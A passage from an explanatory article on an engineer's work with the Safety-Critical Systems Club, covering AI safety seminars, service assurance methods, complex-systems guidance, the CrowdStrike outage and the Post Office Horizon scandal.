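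In autumn 2023 the club's unsigned *Club news* announced that every one-day seminar in 2024 would be about AI. Parsons hosted the first, on 25 April, which covered legal, ethical and regulatory frameworks (Menon, 2024, *Frameworks for Safe AI Systems*). A second, in June, covered how to build and test safe AI (Daniels, 2024, *Developing Safe AI Systems*). The newsletter's interview series featured ChatGPT as its guest in February 2024.

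On 19 June 2025 Parsons hosted a London seminar on safety culture, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *How Safety Culture has to Change with AI* (2025) illustrates how working engineers saw AI tools. Ben Fulford of the engineering company BMT described a hazard analysis in which experts using generative AI did better than either the experts or the AI alone. He thought AI helps most when experienced users do difficult jobs or inexperienced users do easy ones. He also warned that ChatGPT is designed to produce plausible answers rather than true ones.

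Michael Wright, a human factors specialist, showed the audience an essay on AI and safety culture written by Microsoft's Copilot. He and the audience judged it to be about 70% right, but Wright said it was hard to work out which 70%. This is a serious problem for AI-written safety cases, because a reviewer may approve errors unless they check every claim, and using AI may save little time if they do. Fulford's result depended on having experts in the room, and Wright warned that relying on AI may leave people with fewer skills.

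Parsons led the closing discussion and listed subjects that had not come up that day, including regulation, self-driving vehicles and deliberate attacks. He also asked what would count as a near miss when AI is involved, which is a good question. When two aircraft pass too close together, people can usually notice and report it, but if an engineer spots a false statement in an AI-written hazard analysis and deletes it, probably nobody records it. Safety engineers would then lose some of their chances to learn from errors that did no harm.

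### Frontier AI, regulation and loss of control

Parsons has no recorded statement about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) or about humanity losing control of AI. McDermid gave a keynote on frontier AI at the 2025 symposium, according to the University of York's *CfAA team brings fresh perspectives to Safety Critical Systems Symposium* (2025). The data safety guidance has a section on existential risk, but this is the text of the working group Parsons leads, not a personal statement. When Parsons writes about control, he means narrower questions, such as whether an operator or a vehicle makes the final decision.

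McDermid and Parsons expected regulators in nuclear power, civil aviation and rail to take an active part when autonomous systems arrive, by setting requirements, approving changes and monitoring safety. They noted that such a regulator might want to review every change before it goes live. That would be hard to reconcile with frequent software updates, and they did not say which should take priority. These industries already have strong regulators, and Parsons has not publicly proposed any new law or regulator for AI.

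## Services, complex systems and the Post Office Horizon scandal

Parsons's work on shuttles and pallet systems considered the site around the machine as well as the machine itself. His other projects at the club extend to services that depend on several organisations, and to networks that nobody fully understands. He has moved furthest from machinery by applying safety engineering to the Post Office's accounting software, which ruined lives without physically touching anyone.

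### How a service can fail when its systems work

A service includes people, procedures, contracts and maintenance as well as technical systems, according to SCSC's *Service Assurance Working Group* page. In ambulance dispatch, for example, the software may work perfectly while callers wait because nobody agreed who would staff the night shift.

SCSC's *Service Assurance Guidance* (2023) describes a hip replacement in which the surgical team implanted incompatible parts from two manufacturers. Neither part was defective. The team had checked them before opening the packaging but missed the mismatch. A national registry detected it automatically, as intended, but only when staff entered the details several days later. The patient did not need a second operation.

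The Mont Blanc tunnel fire of 1999, which killed 39 people, involved failures in both the tunnel's operation and its equipment. Separate control rooms ran the French and Italian halves of the tunnel and did not coordinate. Fresh air pumped in from the Italian side fed the fire and drove smoke towards the French side. The equipment was also inadequate, extracting fumes at less than half the rate of comparable tunnels. Parsons wrote a service analysis of the fire with Fathi Tarada, James Catmur and Kevin King for the 2023 symposium, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

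The guidance covers more than two dozen accidents and near misses, and some of its labels are strained. It classes a mechanic fitting the wrong washer to a helicopter as a failure of an "installation" service, and railway staff not following a handbook as a failure of a "procedure adherence" service. If following a procedure counts as a service, nearly every human error is a service failure and the term explains very little. The term is more useful where one organisation depends on another and the contract between them includes nothing about safety.

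That situation is common, and standards give little help with it. The group looked at five standards and regulations and found requirements for services in only one, the UK defence standard on safety management. The other four deal with products. The European standard on buying services does cover performance targets, but it treats a missed target only as a reason for financial penalties, which don't address the harm caused when, for example, an ambulance doesn't arrive.

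### The eight-step method

The service assurance group first met in March 2017, and Parsons led it until King took over in October 2023. Its guidance first came out in February 2020 and had reached version 4.0 by May 2025. The group announced version 4.1 for the 2026 symposium. *The Principles of Service Assurance* (Simpson, Scott and colleagues, 2019), which Parsons co-wrote, set out the six principles behind the guidance. Parsons and his co-authors adapted existing principles of software safety, as the data safety group did.

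*A Step-by-Step Methodology for Applying Service Assurance* (Catmur, Parsons and Sleath, 2022) gives engineers a procedure for applying the principles and uses it on the M3, a motorway in southern England. The analysis includes the services that drivers and vehicles provide, as well as those under contract. The steps below follow the version of the procedure in the 2023 guidance. They use a simplified motorway with invented details, where electronic signs warn drivers of queues ahead.

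1. **List the organisations**, starting with the one that lets the main contract. Here they are a road operator, a maintenance contractor and a telecoms company.
2. **Identify what each provides to the level above.** The telecoms company carries messages to the signs, the contractor repairs them, and the operator warns drivers.
3. **Find the agreement behind each service and who is responsible for it.** The two companies have contracts. Drivers have signed nothing, but they expect the signs to work, so the team writes that expectation down.
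4. **Give each service a level of assurance.** At least one supporting service must inherit the level of the service above it. Warning drivers gets a high level, so the repairs or the message link must get one too.
5. **Look for shortfalls.** The telecoms company promises that its link will work 99.9% of the time, but offers no evidence about safety. The link therefore needs a "wrapper", meaning extra assurance that somebody adds around a service that lacks it.
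6. **Allocate the safety requirements** to services that can meet them and have the evidence to show it.
7. **Define the wrapper.** The telecoms company can't promise that drivers will get a warning, but it can promise a working link. The operator adds an alarm for when the link fails, a second link and road patrols.
8. **Check every objective in the guidance**, and either produce evidence that the service meets it or explain why not.

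A link that works 99.9% of the time can be down for almost nine hours a year. A purchasing manager might consider that excellent. The method forces somebody to ask what happens on the road during those nine hours, which is probably its main benefit.

The group's claim that a wrapper turns a non-safety service into a safety-assured one seems too strong. A wrapper can detect a failure and limit the damage, but it doesn't show the customer how the supplier's system works. The second link in the example would help little if both companies rented the same cable.

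Engineers have done at least one real analysis of this kind, using STPA, a technique that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. They examined a new service at National Highways, which runs England's main roads and was bringing the management of faults in about 100,000 roadside devices in-house. The analysis produced 18 requirements for the service's processes and five for the organisation, including plans for malicious fault reports and backup ways to report faults when the service is down. This is more concrete than anything on record for the data guidance. But STPA is a general technique, and the engineers could have used it without the club's help.

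### Complex systems and the CrowdStrike outage

The eight steps depend on somebody being able to draw the whole hierarchy and on each service in it behaving much as its contract specifies. In a complex system, both conditions may fail. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) says complexity depends on how a system's parts interact, not on how many there are. A complex system has "emergent" behaviour, which nobody can explain by examining the parts one at a time. For example, a traffic jam can form on a clear motorway even though every driver brakes correctly and every car works.

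The club set up a Safer Complex Systems group in 2024 to build on the IET's work and on Burton, McDermid and Garnett's 2021 framework, *Safer Complex Systems*. Parsons was the group's acting lead in 2025 and was still the contact for its March 2026 meeting, according to SCSC's *Safer Complex Systems Working Group (SCSWG)* page.

The group's first guidance, SCSC's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems v1*, came out in January 2025. It is based on the view that traditional techniques can't adequately analyse today's complex systems, and an appendix lists the techniques' shortcomings. At every stage of a system's life, engineers are to replace or supplement those techniques with ones that take better account of complexity. They must then justify operating the system without relying on the old assumptions.

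One such assumption is that accidents start with something breaking. A traditional analysis of the motorway signs would list the parts that could fail and combine their probabilities. It could easily miss a day when the signs, the navigation apps and the cars' cruise control all respond correctly to one queue and together create a worse one. A harmful interaction between working parts has no failure rate to start from, and even the failure rates of individual parts can be unreliable. In the May 2025 newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Nick Tudor quotes the European aviation regulator's warning that failure data for drone components may be too imprecise for accurate estimates.

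This guidance is the nearest Parsons has come to the "whole new suite of powerful tools" he wanted in 2022. Richard Hawkins, one of his co-authors on SACE, said in the closing keynote of the club's 2025 symposium that engineers don't need more techniques and should get better at using the ones they have. Hawkins was talking about safety cases, so he and Parsons may not disagree. But a company with one safety engineer can't do everything, and Hawkins's advice will probably help most such companies sooner.

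After the first version of its guidance, members of the complex systems group applied it to possible projects to see how well it worked. *Complex Systems Guidance* (Hobbs and Parsons, 2025) describes surprises that led to changes. The SCSC published the second version, *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)*, in February 2026. No published evidence yet shows that the guidance helps find hazards the older methods miss.

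Parsons's own example of the problem is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to the company's security software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Opening the 2025 symposium, he said the outage cost industry over £100 million and showed that people can build massively interconnected systems they don't fully understand. His figure is very cautious, since published estimates run to billions of dollars.

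The outage is a good example of interconnection but a weaker one of emergent behaviour. The fault was ordinary, and better testing or a gradual release would have caught it or limited the damage. Few people had grasped how many hospitals and airlines relied on the same product. Using the eight-step method, a hospital might have found that it depended on CrowdStrike, but it would not have learned that its suppliers would all be down on the same morning.

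### Horizon and the 2025 keynote

The Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its branches from 1999. Errors in the system could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted more than 700 of them for theft, false accounting and related offences. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds. Some went to prison, some went bankrupt, and some killed themselves. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed convictions en masse.

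Dewi Daniels and Parsons shared a keynote on the scandal at the 2025 symposium. Daniels spoke first and used the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each defence against an accident is a slice with holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. He thought some of the slices in this case were mostly holes. He blamed a lack of competence, curiosity and integrity.

Parsons then turned to prevention, presenting a general eight-layer model that showed typical problems and possible mitigations, and an eight-step plan for improvement. Paul Hampton's report in the May 2025 newsletter doesn't list the layers or steps, but says the fixes covered information, competence, management, culture and support.

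The Swiss cheese model works best when the layers of defence are independent, and in Horizon's case they weren't. Investigators, prosecutors and courts could each have stopped a wrongful conviction, but each tended to trust the computer. Another layer of people who also trusted it would have made little difference. A better defence would have been somebody with access to Horizon's error records and a reason to doubt the system.

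Parsons noted that many of his proposed fixes were already in the Nimrod review, the 2009 report on the loss of an RAF aircraft over Afghanistan. The overlap is a reason to take the fixes seriously, but also to doubt that another list will help, since organisations seem to struggle to remember what they already know. The service guidance has a similar example. In 2017, a train collided with another at London Waterloo after engineers left uncontrolled wiring in a signalling system. Investigators saw similarities with the Clapham Junction crash of 1988, which killed 35 people, and feared that its lessons were "fading from the railway industry's collective memory".

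### Computer evidence in court

The courts trusted Horizon because the law in England and Wales presumes that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters therefore had to cast doubt on a system whose records were held by the Post Office and its supplier. In the keynote, Daniels criticised this presumption. He also thought the legal system favours the rich, and noted that the Post Office spent £250 million on legal fees.

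In 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the rule in criminal cases, and the club sent a submission. The symposium had also discussed the options. Harold Thimbleby, who spoke after Daniels and Parsons, favoured better developers, perhaps formally certified. In a later on-stage interview, he discussed the obstacles to software warranties that would support the use of computer evidence in court.

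Simply abolishing the legal presumption that computers work correctly might force prosecutors to prove that every breathalyser, phone record and shop till was working, even when nobody had reason to doubt it. Safety engineers take a more proportionate approach and demand stronger evidence when more depends on the system. A court could require the owner of a system to disclose its known faults and error logs whenever a conviction rests mainly on its output. Requiring certified developers would help less, because good developers also write bugs, and the subpostmasters' main problem was that they couldn't find out about the bugs in Horizon.

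### How far safety should extend

Parsons announced in the keynote that the club had extended its remit to any system or systems that could cause harm. Hampton's editorial in the club's February 2025 newsletter has a narrower wording, "any computer-based systems and services that could cause harm". Parsons and Hampton both say that Horizon was not usually regarded as a safety system, but that its effects on people were too serious to ignore.

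The obvious objection is that almost any system can harm somebody. Payroll software can leave a family without rent money, and a dating app can introduce someone to a violent partner. If all such harm counts as a safety matter, the word "safety" no longer identifies the work that needs a safety engineer. Auditors, lawyers and consumer regulators already deal with much of it, and experience of train brakes doesn't qualify anyone to judge a fraud prosecution. A volunteer club also has limited time, and people still die from failures in the areas it has long covered.

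The objection is right about methods, but an engineer should still start by asking how a system could harm people. People died because of Horizon, and it would be odd for a safety club to ignore those deaths because no machine caused them directly. Parsons's old headline test from Logica might have worked well here, since "Computer error sends innocent postmistress to jail" is easy to imagine. A search for physical hazards in an accounting package would have found almost nothing. A wide remit is reasonable if it means asking how every system could harm people and saving the full safety process for those that could cause serious harm.

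SCSC's *Service Assurance Guidance Version 3* (2022) excluded banking because it was critical but not safety-related, and the 2023 edition, which Parsons helped to update, kept the exclusion. The data safety group's severity scale, which counts injuries and deaths, had no obvious place for a wrongful conviction. An engineer who applied these documents to a new system like Horizon would probably have concluded that it was not their responsibility.
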